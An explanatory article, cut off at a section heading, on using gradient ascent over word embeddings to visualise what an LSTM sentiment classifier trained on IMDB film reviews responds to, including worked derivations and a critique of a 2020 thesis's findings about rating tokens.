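# Gradient ascent over word embeddings to visualise what an LSTM sentiment classifier responds to

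## What does it mean to ask which input a text classifier responds to most?

A sentiment classifier is a program that estimates whether the writer of a text approved or disapproved of its subject. The simplest kind has two answers, positive and negative, and outputs the probability that the text is positive, as a number between 0 and 1. Researchers build it by training a neural network on texts whose sentiment they already know, rather than by writing rules by hand. The network is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly agree with the known labels.

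The trained network may classify well, but its weights aren't labelled with what they detect. One way to find out is to pick a number inside the network, or its final output, and search for the input that makes that number as large as possible. If the number rises with praise, the search should end on something like praise. Researchers call this activation maximisation, and they developed it for images, where anyone can look at the result.

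Film reviews are convenient for training sentiment classifiers because reviewers often attach a star rating, which can serve as the label. The most relevant collection here is the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, which Maas, Daly and colleagues introduced in 2011 and which most people call the IMDB dataset, after the Internet Movie Database. It has 50,000 labelled reviews, half positive and half negative, split equally into training and test sets, and another 50,000 without labels. Reviews rated 7 or more out of 10 count as positive, and those rated 4 or less count as negative. The labelled sets leave out reviews with ratings in between, so a classifier trained on them learns to separate positive reviews from negative ones without seeing any middling ones. The compilers also allowed at most 30 reviews per film and put no film in both the training and test sets. This keeps a network from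 scoring well on the test by memorising film titles, although it can still memorise them during training.

### From words to a probability

A network computes with numbers, so it represents each word as a vector, or ordered list of numbers, called a word embedding. The embeddings form a table with one row per vocabulary item, and the network looks up the row for each word it reads. *An Integrative Approach to Visualizing Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lopes, 2020), the master's thesis that tried activation maximisation on an LSTM trained on the IMDB reviews, used a vocabulary of 25,000 tokens (words and word-like items) with 100 numbers for each, or 2.5 million entries in total. The vectors came from Word2Vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The useful information is in a row's position relative to the other rows, and a single entry usually means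 nothing to a human reader.

The LSTM then processes the embeddings in order, one word at a time. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries information forward from each word to the next. It does this with two vectors: a cell state C, which serves as its longer memory, and a hidden state h, which it passes on as output. At step t it takes the current word's embedding xₜ and the previous step's hₜ₋₁ and Cₜ₋₁, and computes the following.

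| Part | Equation | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f) | Sets what fraction of each old cell value to keep. |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i) | Sets what fraction of the new material to let in. |
| Candidate | C̃ₜ = tanh(W_C · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_C) | Computes the new material from the current word and the previous hidden state. |
| Cell state | Cₜ = fₜ ⊙ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ C̃ₜ | Adds what remains of the old memory to what enters of the new. |
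| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o) | Sets how much of the memory to show at this step. |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(Cₜ) | Produces the visible part of the memory, with every value between −1 and 1. |

Here [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] is the two vectors joined end to end, the W's and b's are weights learned in training, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so its output can act as a fraction, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

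Suppose one entry of the cell state is 0.5, and the next word produces a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.6 and a candidate of −0.8. The new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.03, so a single word has nearly erased what the entry held. If the entry had been −0.5, the same gates and candidate would have moved it to −0.93. The gates also depend on hₜ₋₁ as well as on the word. The question of which word this unit responds to most therefore has no definite answer until we fix the preceding context.

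A final layer turns the hidden state after the last word, h_T, into a score, s = V · h_T + c, and σ(s) is the probability of "positive". A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. Lopes trained a classifier with two LSTM layers of 256 hidden units each (a hidden unit is one entry of the hidden state). The second layer takes the first layer's hidden states as its input. By the equations above, the two layers have close to 900,000 weights in total.

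### Training turned round

Training uses gradients to adjust the classifier's weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes a slope for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The training procedure then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many texts without changing the texts themselves.

Gradient ascent on an input swaps the two. The weights stay fixed, and the procedure adjusts the numbers at the input so as to raise a chosen target, for example the activation of one hidden unit or the score for "positive". Write a(x) for the target as a function of the input x. One step is

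x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where ∂a/∂x is the list of slopes of the target with respect to each input number and η is a small step size. The procedure repeats the step until the target stops rising. Every operation in the table above is smooth, so these slopes exist for an LSTM, and the software that computes gradients for training can compute them too.

The name and the general formulation come from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They began from a simpler idea, which was to find the training images that activate a unit most strongly, and they saw several problems with it. It is unclear how many images to keep, what the images have in common, and which part of each image does the work. So they dropped the restriction to existing images and looked for

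x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

that is, the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed overall size ρ. Some such limit is necessary. A first-layer unit's total input is a linear function of the image, and without a limit one could raise it forever by turning up the contrast.

"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" reports gradient ascent on two kinds of network trained without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs. Surprisingly, most of nine runs for a unit, each started from random pixels, led to roughly the same pattern, although nothing guarantees that a unit's activation has only one peak. When each unit's best pattern was fed to the other units, the patterns proved mostly specific to the unit they came from. Both results are encouraging, but they concern small image networks, and a unit in an LSTM may well have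 several peaks.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised the score of a class minus a penalty for large pixel values, and the resulting images each showed several recognisable aspects of the class jumbled together. They used the raw score rather than the probability because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the others fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were poorer. A sentiment classifier with a single output score has no other class scores to lower, so it does not have this problem.

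The technique reached a wide public in 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*. They started from random noise and adjusted it towards what an image network classified as a banana. This worked badly until they constrained the picture to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. When they did the same for dumbbells, the pictures showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, and they suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without one. Two weeks later they published a code example called *DeepDream* (2015). The dumbbell example still shows why the method is useful, since the picture exposed an accident of the training data that an accuracy figure would have hidden. But the picture was easy to interpret because anyone can recognise an arm.

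By the time Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in 2017, much of the effort had gone into constraints. Unconstrained ascent tends to produce an image full of fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly but in which a person sees little or nothing. Tighter constraints give more natural pictures, but some of what appears in them may come from the constraint and not from the network. Olah and colleagues still preferred optimisation to searching through existing images when the aim was to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. They also showed how a single optimum can mislead. One unit's best image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they searched again for several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some of the results had no eyes, and the unit was better described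 as responding to fur. The real photographs that activated it included one of a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture.

Vision researchers still use the method. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied it to three convolutional networks (the older standard design for images) and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. To suppress noise, they adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. All four networks produced recognisable images of the classes, such as red and black spots for "ladybug", though the transformer's were more diffuse. They used the same method to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them. Because the method can produce both kinds of image, a high activation by itself does not show that the input contains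 what the unit normally detects.

### A different question from "why this verdict?"

Much of the work on explaining text classifiers tries to explain one decision on one text, such as why a classifier labels "I hate the movie" negative. Attribution methods do this by scoring how much each word of the text contributed to the output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied this approach to LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks, which they trained on a collection of 11,855 sentences with sentiment labels. For each word, they computed the slope of the class score with respect to every number in its embedding and used the size of the slope as the word's importance. "Hate" stood out in all their models, and more sharply in the LSTM than in the simple recurrent network.

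Attribution and activation maximisation use the same kind of slope. Attribution computes it once, at a real sentence. Activation maximisation moves the input a step along the slope, recomputes the slope there and repeats, often for hundreds of steps, until the input may not resemble anything a person has written. Simonyan and colleagues used both methods on images and distinguished the optimised picture, which represents a class, from the map of important pixels in one photograph.

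Attribution and activation maximisation cannot replace each other. Attribution can show that "hate" mattered in a particular sentence, but not whether "loathe" would have mattered more. Activation maximisation searches over all inputs, so it does little to explain why the classifier got a particular review wrong. Attribution is also not a gold standard for checking activation maximisation. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the slopes for the simple recurrent network pointed almost entirely to the second clause, yet the network correctly classed the sentence as very negative. Li and colleagues took this as a limitation of the slopes, which are only a rough guide when a network is far from linear.

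### Why text is harder than images

Erhan and colleagues stated the assumption that inputs can be displayed and mean something to people. Later work on images could take this for granted. Any grid of pixel values can be displayed as an image, even if the result is ugly or looks like static.

With embeddings, however, people can understand only the input vectors that belong to a word in the vocabulary, as Lopes points out. His table has 25,000 of these vectors, each made of 100 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10³⁰ possible vectors, and the actual numbers can take far more than two. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which people can still make out, but the midpoint between the embeddings of "good" and "film" almost certainly belongs to no word, although an LSTM can process it like any other vector.

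A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to a word's embedding, but no two words have embeddings that close together. Gradient ascent therefore leaves the vocabulary at its first step, and the plain version of the method does nothing to bring it back. The result is an optimised vector that need not belong to any word.

Trying every word in turn would avoid the problem, and this is feasible for a one-word input with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. But there are 625 million possible two-word inputs and about 10⁴⁴ ten-word inputs. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) reviews methods for networks that process sequences. The text studies it describes under maximum activation matched real passages with the units those passages activated most, while its examples of inputs generated by gradient came from DNA sequences and time series. This may be because a time series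 can be plotted as a curve, and DNA, though discrete like text, has an alphabet of only four letters.

A failed search is harder to spot with a text classifier than with an image network, where failure usually shows up as noise in the picture. A column of 100 numbers looks much the same whether it lies close to words of praise or in a region that no film review could reach. To judge the result, researchers have to translate the numbers into words or force the search to end on real words, and those words may owe as much to this extra step as to the classifier.

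## How does gradient ascent change a word embedding to raise an LSTM activation?

An optimised vector reflects both the classifier and the search that produced it, and a reader who wants to translate it into words needs to know which of its features come from each. For an LSTM, one can work out much of this by hand because the equations are short.

### The procedure

In the simplest case the input is a single word and the network starts with an empty memory. The procedure then runs as follows.

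1. Freeze the weights and choose a target a, such as the activation of one hidden unit.
2. Fill a vector x, as long as a word embedding, with random numbers.
3. Run the network forwards with x in place of a word's embedding, and record a(x).
4. Run backpropagation from a(x) to the input. This gives the gradient ∂a/∂x, with one slope for each entry of x.
5. Replace x by x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
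6. Go back to the forward pass, and stop once a step raises the target by less than a small threshold.

Anyone who writes out the gradient by hand can check it by changing one entry of x slightly and measuring how much the target changes. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) mentions this check as an advantage of using the full gradient.

The step has to be small because the slopes are accurate only near the current x. A small step raises the target by roughly η · ‖∂a/∂x‖², so a threshold on the rise is also a threshold on the gradient's length. With Lopes's settings, a step size of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.000001, the search stops when that length falls below about 0.01. This happens near a peak but also on any flat stretch, however low, so the search can stop without reaching a peak.

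As a precaution, researchers commonly run gradient ascent from several starting points. Erhan and colleagues kept the best of nine runs for each unit of their image networks, and found that one step size worked for all the units in a layer. For units with several distinct peaks, they suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Averaging is risky with embeddings because the activation may be low at the midpoint between two peaks.

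### The gradient for one word and one unit

The next results are derivations from the LSTM equations, not published findings. Take one hidden unit in the first layer, a single word x, and a memory that starts at zero. With no earlier hidden state, each gate depends only on the word. Let w_i, w_g and w_o be the rows of 100 weights that connect the word to this unit's input gate, candidate and output gate, and write g for the candidate value. Then

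i = σ(w_i · x + b_i), g = tanh(w_g · x + b_g), o = σ(w_o · x + b_o)

C = i · g and h = o · tanh(C)

The forget gate has dropped out, because it multiplies an old cell value of zero. Differentiating h with the chain rule gives

∂h/∂x = α_i w_i + α_g w_g + α_o w_o

where the three coefficients are ordinary numbers:

- α_i = o · (1 − tanh²C) · g · i(1 − i)
- α_g = o · (1 − tanh²C) · i · (1 − g²)
- α_o = tanh(C) · o(1 − o)

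The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of three weight rows. The general backward equations in Greff and colleagues have the same form, plus a fourth term for the forget gate, which is zero here. In the plain image networks of Erhan and colleagues, the input that most activates a first-layer unit is proportional to that unit's single row of weights. The gradient for an LSTM unit instead combines three rows, in proportions that change as x changes.

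The coefficient α_g is always positive, so ascent pushes x towards a higher candidate value g. The other two coefficients have the same sign as g, so ascent opens the input and output gates when g is positive and closes them when g is negative, because letting less of a negative value through also raises h.

Every step of plain ascent is a combination of the same three rows, so x can move in at most three independent directions. In a space of 100 dimensions, that leaves 97 independent directions at right angles to all three rows (assuming that no row is a combination of the other two), and x keeps its random starting position along them. This is hard to see in the printed vector because all 100 entries change.

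These leftovers can be large. If the starting entries are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the 97 untouched dimensions have a typical combined length of √(97/3), or about 5.7. With rows of length 1, ascent moves the vector by a similar amount in the remaining three dimensions, as the example below shows. Any comparison of the resulting vector with the vocabulary would therefore partly reflect the random start.

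The restriction applies only to plain gradient steps. Optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop rescale each entry's step separately, so the step is generally no longer a combination of the three rows and also moves x along directions that don't affect the unit. *Feature Visualization* treats such rescaling as a change in how one measures distance, which leaves the peaks where they are but may lead the search to a different one. When 97 directions don't affect the unit, the choice of optimiser alone can determine most of the numbers in the result.

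### A ceiling that no vector reaches

The same equations keep h below tanh(1), which is about 0.762. Both i and o lie strictly between 0 and 1, and g lies strictly between −1 and 1, so C stays below 1. No finite vector can bring h to this limit, because i, g and o would all have to equal 1, and σ and tanh equal 1 only at infinity.

Vectors can bring h as close to 0.762 as one likes, though. Moving outwards along a direction d whose dot product with each of the three rows is positive raises all three quantities towards 1. Such a direction exists whenever the three rows are linearly independent, because the three products can then be chosen freely. If the rows are also nearly at right angles to each other, each product is positive for about half of all directions, nearly independently of the other two, so about one direction in eight qualifies.

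So no vector maximises this unit. The activation approaches the same limit along every direction in a large cone, and the starting point and stopping rule determine where in that cone the search ends. The exception is a unit whose rows conflict. For example, if the output row were exactly opposite to the candidate row, anything that raised the candidate would close the output gate, and a finite vector could give the highest activation. Three rows of 100 learned weights are very unlikely to line up that exactly.

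### An example in two dimensions

This example uses a two-number embedding, which is small enough to follow by hand. All biases are zero, and the rows are w_i = (1, 0), w_g = (1, 1) and w_o = (0, 1). The input gate therefore responds to the first number, the output gate to the second, and the candidate to their sum.

| x | i | g | o | h | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | (0.250, 0.250) |
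| (1, 1) | 0.731 | 0.964 | 0.731 | 0.444 | (0.111, 0.143) |
| (3, 3) | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.706 | (0.019, 0.033) |
| (10, 10) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.762 | (0.00002, 0.00003) |
| (5, 1) | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.555 | (0.002, 0.149) |
| (50, 10) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.762 | (0.00000, 0.00003) |
| (−3, −3) | 0.047 | −1.000 | 0.047 | −0.002 | (−0.002, −0.002) |

At the origin the candidate is zero, so α_i and α_o vanish and the gradient is a quarter of the candidate row. By (3, 3) the candidate has almost reached its limit, and only the two gates can still increase much. The vectors (10, 10) and (50, 10) give the same activation to three decimals, although they point in different directions and one is more than three times as long as the other. If these were word embeddings, they might well have different neighbours.

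Ascent fails in the last row of the table. At (−3, −3) the candidate is close to −1 and both gates are nearly shut, so h is slightly below zero. The gradient points further away from the origin, because closing the gates completely brings h up to zero. Ascent from here never reaches the region where h is 0.7. With the step size and threshold that Lopes used, the first step would raise h by about 0.0000001, and the search would meet the convergence criterion immediately. Detecting this failure requires recording the final activation as well as whether the run converged.

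### Saturation

Saturated gates cause both the failure at (−3, −3) and the tiny gradients at (10, 10). A gate is saturated when its value is near 0 or 1, where it hardly responds to its input. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when a gate is half open, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so a saturated gate multiplies its part of the gradient by almost zero.

Saturation makes the last part of the ascent extremely slow. In the two-dimensional example, starting from the origin with a step size of 0.01, the activation reaches about 0.55 after 1,000 steps and about 0.74 after 10,000. The remaining gap to 0.762 then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of steps. A stopping threshold of 0.000001 ends the run after about 15,000 steps, near (4.1, 4.6), with an activation of 0.747. A threshold a hundred times stricter ends it after more than 140,000 steps, at about (6.4,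 7.0), with an activation of 0.760. The stricter threshold makes the vector about 50 per cent longer but raises the activation by less than 2 per cent.

If the run starts at (5, 1) instead, with the original threshold, it ends near (5.3, 4.3), where h is 0.75. The activation is practically the same as from the origin, but the first number is now the larger one instead of the second. If both runs continued forever, their vectors would gradually turn towards the diagonal, but both numbers grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, so no practical run would get there.

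Researchers have found the same slowness in LSTM training. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a toy problem in which gradient descent adjusts a gate's weights so that the gate stays open. With an ordinary sigmoid gate, the distance between the gate's value and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the training time. The paper proposes a gate function that saturates faster, and this function kept its advantage in experiments with RMSprop or Adam. Activation maximisation cannot use this solution because it has to leave the trained network unchanged.

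In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) measured how often LSTM gates saturate on real text, counting a gate as saturated when its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Their LSTMs predicted the next character of a text and were not sentiment classifiers. Many gates in the upper layers spent much of their time close to fully open or fully shut, while those in the first layer were far less extreme. Gradient ascent pushes gates towards their limits, so the gates at its end points are probably more saturated than they ever are in ordinary use.

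### Deeper units and the output score

The restriction to three rows does not apply to a unit in the second layer, because that unit receives the activations of all the first-layer units. Each of these depends on the word through its own three rows, so 256 first-layer units give 768 rows, far more than the 100 needed to span the embedding space. The corresponding gradient that Erhan and colleagues wrote down for a plain two-layer network also mixes all the first-layer rows. The restriction does not apply to a sentiment classifier's output score either, because the score depends on all the hidden units of the last layer.

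Gradient ascent on a deep target can therefore move the embedding x in every direction, but x will keep much of its starting value in directions where the first-layer rows have little weight.

A second-layer unit receives the word only through first-layer activations, which all lie between −0.762 and 0.762 after one word. These bounded inputs can't drive its gates all the way to their limits, so its own upper limit is below 0.762. As x moves outwards along almost any direction, each first-layer unit approaches 0.762 or −0.762 if its input and output gates both open, and 0 if either closes. The second-layer unit's activation therefore levels off far from the origin. Its highest value may lie on such a plateau or at a finite vector where the first-layer units take intermediate values, and there may be many local peaks. Only experiments can determine which of these holds for a given classifier.

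### Several words

For an input of T words, gradient ascent adjusts all T word vectors at once. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) did this with a network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, that they had trained on image captions.

A longer input allows a higher activation h. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, point out that an entry of the cell state can grow by at most 1 at each step. After T words the entry is below T, so h stays below tanh(T), which is 0.964 for two words and 0.995 for three. To get close to this limit, the unit has to retain its cell state and add to it at every word.

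The gradient for an early word has to pass back through every later step. Let s_t stand for the whole memory after word t, that is, the cell state and hidden state together, and let J_k be the table of slopes that tells how s_k responds to s_{k−1}. Then

∂a/∂x_t = ∂a/∂s_T · J_T · J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{t+1} · ∂s_t/∂x_t

The formula for the last word contains no factors of J, while the formula for the first word of a 20-word input contains 19. A product of many factors tends to become either very small or very large.

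The gradient reaches the first word most directly through the cell state. Each step multiplies the old cell value by the forget gate, so the first word's influence along this route is scaled by the product of all the later forget gates. If each gate is 0.9, about 35 per cent of the influence is left after ten further words and 12 per cent after twenty. If each is 0.5, about a thousandth is left after ten. The other routes run through the hidden state, which affects all the gates at the next step. Kanuparthi and colleagues show that the contributions from these routes contain powers of the recurrent weights, so when the weights are large they can grow quickly and outweigh the contribution from the cell state. Early words would then receive large, erratic steps instead of tiny ones.

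*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) analyses the case of smaller weights and reduces each step's factor to approximately o · (1 − tanh²C) · f. This probably overstates how quickly the gradient fades, because the cell state passes from step to step with the factor f alone. The paper's experiments do show fading, however. An LSTM correctly classified 98.6 per cent of artificial series from features in the middle of the series, although its gradients there were almost zero.

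As a result, the vectors at early positions may hardly move from their random start during ascent. Each position contributes to the rise in the target according to the square of its gradient, so a position with 12 per cent of the last word's gradient contributes only about 1.5 per cent as much. The stopping rule makes this worse, because the total rise can fall below the threshold once the last few vectors have settled, even if the first ones have barely changed. Such a result doesn't show that the classifier is insensitive to the first words. To check, one can record how far each vector has moved, or hold the later words fixed and optimise an early one alone.

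The forget gate also gives later words a new role. Once the memory is no longer empty, the gradient for a word contains a term for the forget gate's weight row, and the sign of that term depends on what the cell already holds. If the old value is positive, ascent pushes the word towards keeping it, and if it is negative, towards erasing it. An optimised vector in second position may thus be good at preserving the first word's effect and add little of its own. (For a first-layer unit this also makes four rows instead of three for the last word, and leaves 96 dimensions untouched. Earlier words escape the restriction, because they influence the unit through the hidden states of all 256 units.)

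### Which number to maximise

A researcher can aim at a single hidden unit, at the score s before the final σ, or at the probability of "positive".

A hidden unit is the natural target for finding out what the network has learned to detect, but the sign of its activation is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of a unit's candidate row and bias, and of every weight applied to the unit's output, negates its activation without changing the function the classifier computes. A unit that tracks sentiment is therefore as likely to be low for praise as high. To find out what it does, one should search for its minimum as well as its maximum, and look at its weight in the score.

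A single unit can also be too easy to maximise. Poerner and colleagues found this with GRU units, whose tanh saturates readily. When activations are all near the maximum, they can't be used to tell good inputs from bad ones. Poerner and colleagues instead maximised the average activation of groups of units that tend to be active together. For the outputs of their language model, they used the score before it is turned into a probability.

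The score of a sentiment classifier is a weighted sum of the last layer's hidden units. Each unit stays between −1 and 1, so the score also has a ceiling, but it can keep rising through the other units after some have saturated. Gradient ascent on the score directly shows what the classifier counts as positive. However, many different combinations of unit activations give the same score, so a high score doesn't reveal which features produced it.

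The probability p = σ(s) rises whenever the score rises, so both have their peaks at the same vectors. Their gradients point the same way too, and differ only in length:

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂s/∂x

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.98, so a search on the probability slows down as p approaches 1. If the search stops when the gradient's length falls to 0.01, it may stop at p = 0.98 while the score is still rising by about 0.5 per unit of distance.

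For a sentiment LSTM with a single output, the score is a better target than the probability because the σ that produces the probability saturates, which makes it harder to optimise through. *Feature Visualization* suggests that scores may give better images in image networks for a similar reason, that the function producing the probabilities is harder to optimise through. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores in image networks because of competition between classes, which doesn't apply to a single output.

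### What a length penalty changes

Because plain ascent can run outwards indefinitely, most versions of the method limit the size of the input. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average size of the training examples. With the kind of penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise becomes

a(x) − λ‖x‖²

where λ sets how much length costs. For a hidden unit or a score this guarantees a best vector at a finite distance, since the target has a ceiling and the penalty grows without limit.

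In the two-dimensional example, with λ = 0.01 the best vector is about (2.1, 2.5), where h is 0.66, and with λ = 0.001 it is about (4.0, 4.4), where h is 0.745. A run from (−3, −3) now turns back towards the origin, because the penalty pulls it that way much more strongly than the closing gates push it away. The result therefore depends less on the starting point and more on the researcher's choice of λ.

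The penalty also removes the leftover random starting values. At each step it shrinks x by a small fraction in every direction. The target's gradient counteracts this shrinkage along the three rows but not along the other 97 directions, where the starting values decay to zero. The final vector is therefore a combination of the three rows alone. Rescaling the vector to a fixed length has the same effect if the run continues until the direction stops changing. Starting from zero, as Simonyan and colleagues did with their images, also avoids the leftovers. In an LSTM unit with zero biases, the first step from zero is exactly along the candidate row.

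A strong penalty keeps x short, which holds the gates near the values set by their biases. If those biases are near zero, the optimised vector is close to the candidate row and shows little about what opens the gates. A weak penalty lets the gate rows dominate, but the long vectors and saturation return. Since no value of λ is neutral, a sensible compromise is to choose one that makes the optimised vector about as long as a typical word embedding.

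With a penalty, the score and the probability no longer have the same peaks. Maximising the probability p minus λ‖x‖² effectively maximises the score with a penalty 1/(p(1 − p)) times as strong. At p = 0.98 that is about 50 times, so the same λ gives a much shorter vector when the target is the probability. Two studies using the same network and the same λ could therefore get different optimised vectors if one maximised the score and the other the probability.

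Limiting the vector's length does not bring it closer to a real word, since a vector of typical length can still point in a direction where there are no words. The limit also favours vectors near zero. This suited Simonyan and colleagues because their training images were centred on zero, and they added the average image back afterwards, but the average word embedding may lie elsewhere. If so, it makes more sense to penalise distance from the average embedding, so that the search at least stays in the part of the space where the words are.

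## What did the method find in an LSTM trained on film reviews?

The most direct test of the method on a sentiment LSTM is in Lopes's master's thesis, submitted to the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon in October 2020. He wanted to explain one classifier in several ways: by scoring the words of a given review, finding the inputs the network responds to most, and retrieving similar reviews from the training set. The gradient search is only one part of this work, and its results fill about a page.

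### The classifier and the search

Lopes divided the labelled training reviews into 17,500 for training and 7,500 for validation during development, and kept the standard 25,000 test reviews for the final evaluation. After five passes through the training reviews, the network classified 93.21 per cent of them correctly, but only 84.98 per cent of the validation reviews and 84.64 per cent of the test reviews. The best classifiers of the time exceeded 95 per cent on the test. The gap between training and test accuracy means that some of what the network learned applies only to its training reviews, and an input that maximises its output may reflect those peculiarities too.

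The search adjusted one word vector, with the network's memory empty. Lopes drew each of the vector's 100 starting numbers uniformly at random between the lowest and highest values that any vocabulary word has in that position. This probably started the search outside the region where the words lie. If the values in each position follow a bell curve, the extremes among 25,000 words are about four standard deviations from the average, and a vector drawn this way is about 2.3 times as far from the average embedding as a typical word is.

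It is less clear what Lopes maximised. His short summary of the thesis gives the target as hₜ, a list of 256 activations that must be reduced to a single number before it can be maximised. The thesis refers in one place to the activation of an LSTM cell and in another to the network's output. If he maximised the output, a high final probability of "positive" shows only that the search worked. The same probability would be a finding about a hidden unit if he maximised that unit, because nothing in the procedure would favour positive text over negative. Lopes treats the probability as a sign that the optimisation succeeded, which better fits maximising the output.

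### What came out

The optimised vector, a single artificial word, gave a probability of 0.98 for "positive", the same as a whole favourable review that Lopes took from the website Rotten Tomatoes. A comparison with single real words would be more useful. Lopes had the numbers for one, because he also ran a corpus search in which he fed the network each of the 25,000 vocabulary tokens as a one-word input, but he doesn't report the highest probability that any of them reached. If "10/10" alone gives 0.97, for example, gradient ascent gained almost nothing by leaving the vocabulary.

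To interpret the vector, Lopes listed the ten vocabulary words closest to it by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). Four of the ten were film ratings, including low ones such as "3/10". The other six varied in grammatical type. Ratings also ranked highest in the corpus search, and Lopes describes these as positive. He concluded that ratings produce the highest activations in the network's last layer.

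Four of the ten nearest words are ratings, which is far more than chance would give. If the vocabulary contains, say, 40 such tokens, ten words drawn at random would include one about one time in 60. But the ten nearest words aren't independent draws. If the ratings lie close together in the embedding space, a vector near one is near several, so the four count for little more than a single observation.

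Both methods showed that ratings matter, but Lopes goes further and writes that they gave the same results. The corpus search ranks words by how the network responds to them, while the nearest-word list ranks them by the direction of their embeddings, and only the nearest-word list is known to contain bad ratings.

### Does "3/10" raise the output?

Lopes infers from the bad ratings in the list that the network activates strongly whenever the input contains a score. This doesn't follow, because we can compute the similarity between the optimised vector and "3/10" from the embedding table without running the network on "3/10".

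The classifier can give very different scores to two words with similar embeddings. For example, two embeddings of length 5 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would be close neighbours in most vocabularies, but the distance between them is 5 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 2.2. If the classifier's score changes by 2 for each unit of distance along the line that joins them, their scores differ by about 4.5, which is enough for one word to get a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.10.

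The corpus search must have computed the network's output for "3/10", so checking that number would settle the question. A high output would be odd, because reviews rated 3 are labelled "negative" in this dataset and the network would have learned the opposite of what the data contain. More likely, the network separates good ratings from bad ones and the cosine list doesn't, because words from similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. Lopes himself attributes the bad ratings to cosine similarity, which groups related words together, but he still draws the inference despite this good reason to reject it.

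The inference could still be right if the target was a hidden unit that detects all kinds of ratings. But then the corpus search for that unit should have ranked bad ratings near the top along with good ones.

### Are ratings a sound cue or a shortcut?

Lopes finds the ratings reassuring because they state the reviewer's opinion objectively and the network was right to use them. This view has some merit. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, chose film reviews for their early experiments partly because reviewers often sum up their opinion in a rating that a program can extract. They used these ratings as labels, so nobody had to label the reviews by hand.

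The IMDB labels are themselves ratings sorted into two groups, so a review that ends with "8/10" contains its own label, and a classifier can get it right without processing the rest. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) avoided this by using a program to remove explicit ratings from the reviews they collected. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) count ratings in IMDB reviews as an artifact, meaning a correlation in the training data that isn't part of the task. They reason that the task is presumably to infer sentiment from text that doesn't state the answer.

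Which view is right depends on where the classifier will be used. Relying on "8/10" is sensible if it will read more reviews from the same website. The cue is useless in letters of complaint, and it could cause errors in texts with dates, where "4/10" may mean a day in April or October.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, searched the IMDB dataset for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and "4 / 10" and found them in at least 12 per cent of the reviews, spread evenly over positive and negative reviews and over the training and test sets. At that rate, Lopes's 17,500 training reviews would have contained about 2,100 with a rating, plenty for the LSTM to learn from.

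The same figure limits how much ratings can contribute to accuracy. A classifier that read every rating correctly and guessed on all other reviews would be right about 56 per cent of the time (the 12 per cent with a rating plus half of the remaining 88). Even if 20 per cent of reviews had ratings, it would reach only 60 per cent. Lopes's network reached almost 85, so most of its performance must come from other words. The search that ended at ratings looks for the input with the strongest effect, however rarely it occurs, so a reader could easily mistake Lopes's word list for a description of how the network usually classifies reviews.

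#### Evidence from other classifiers

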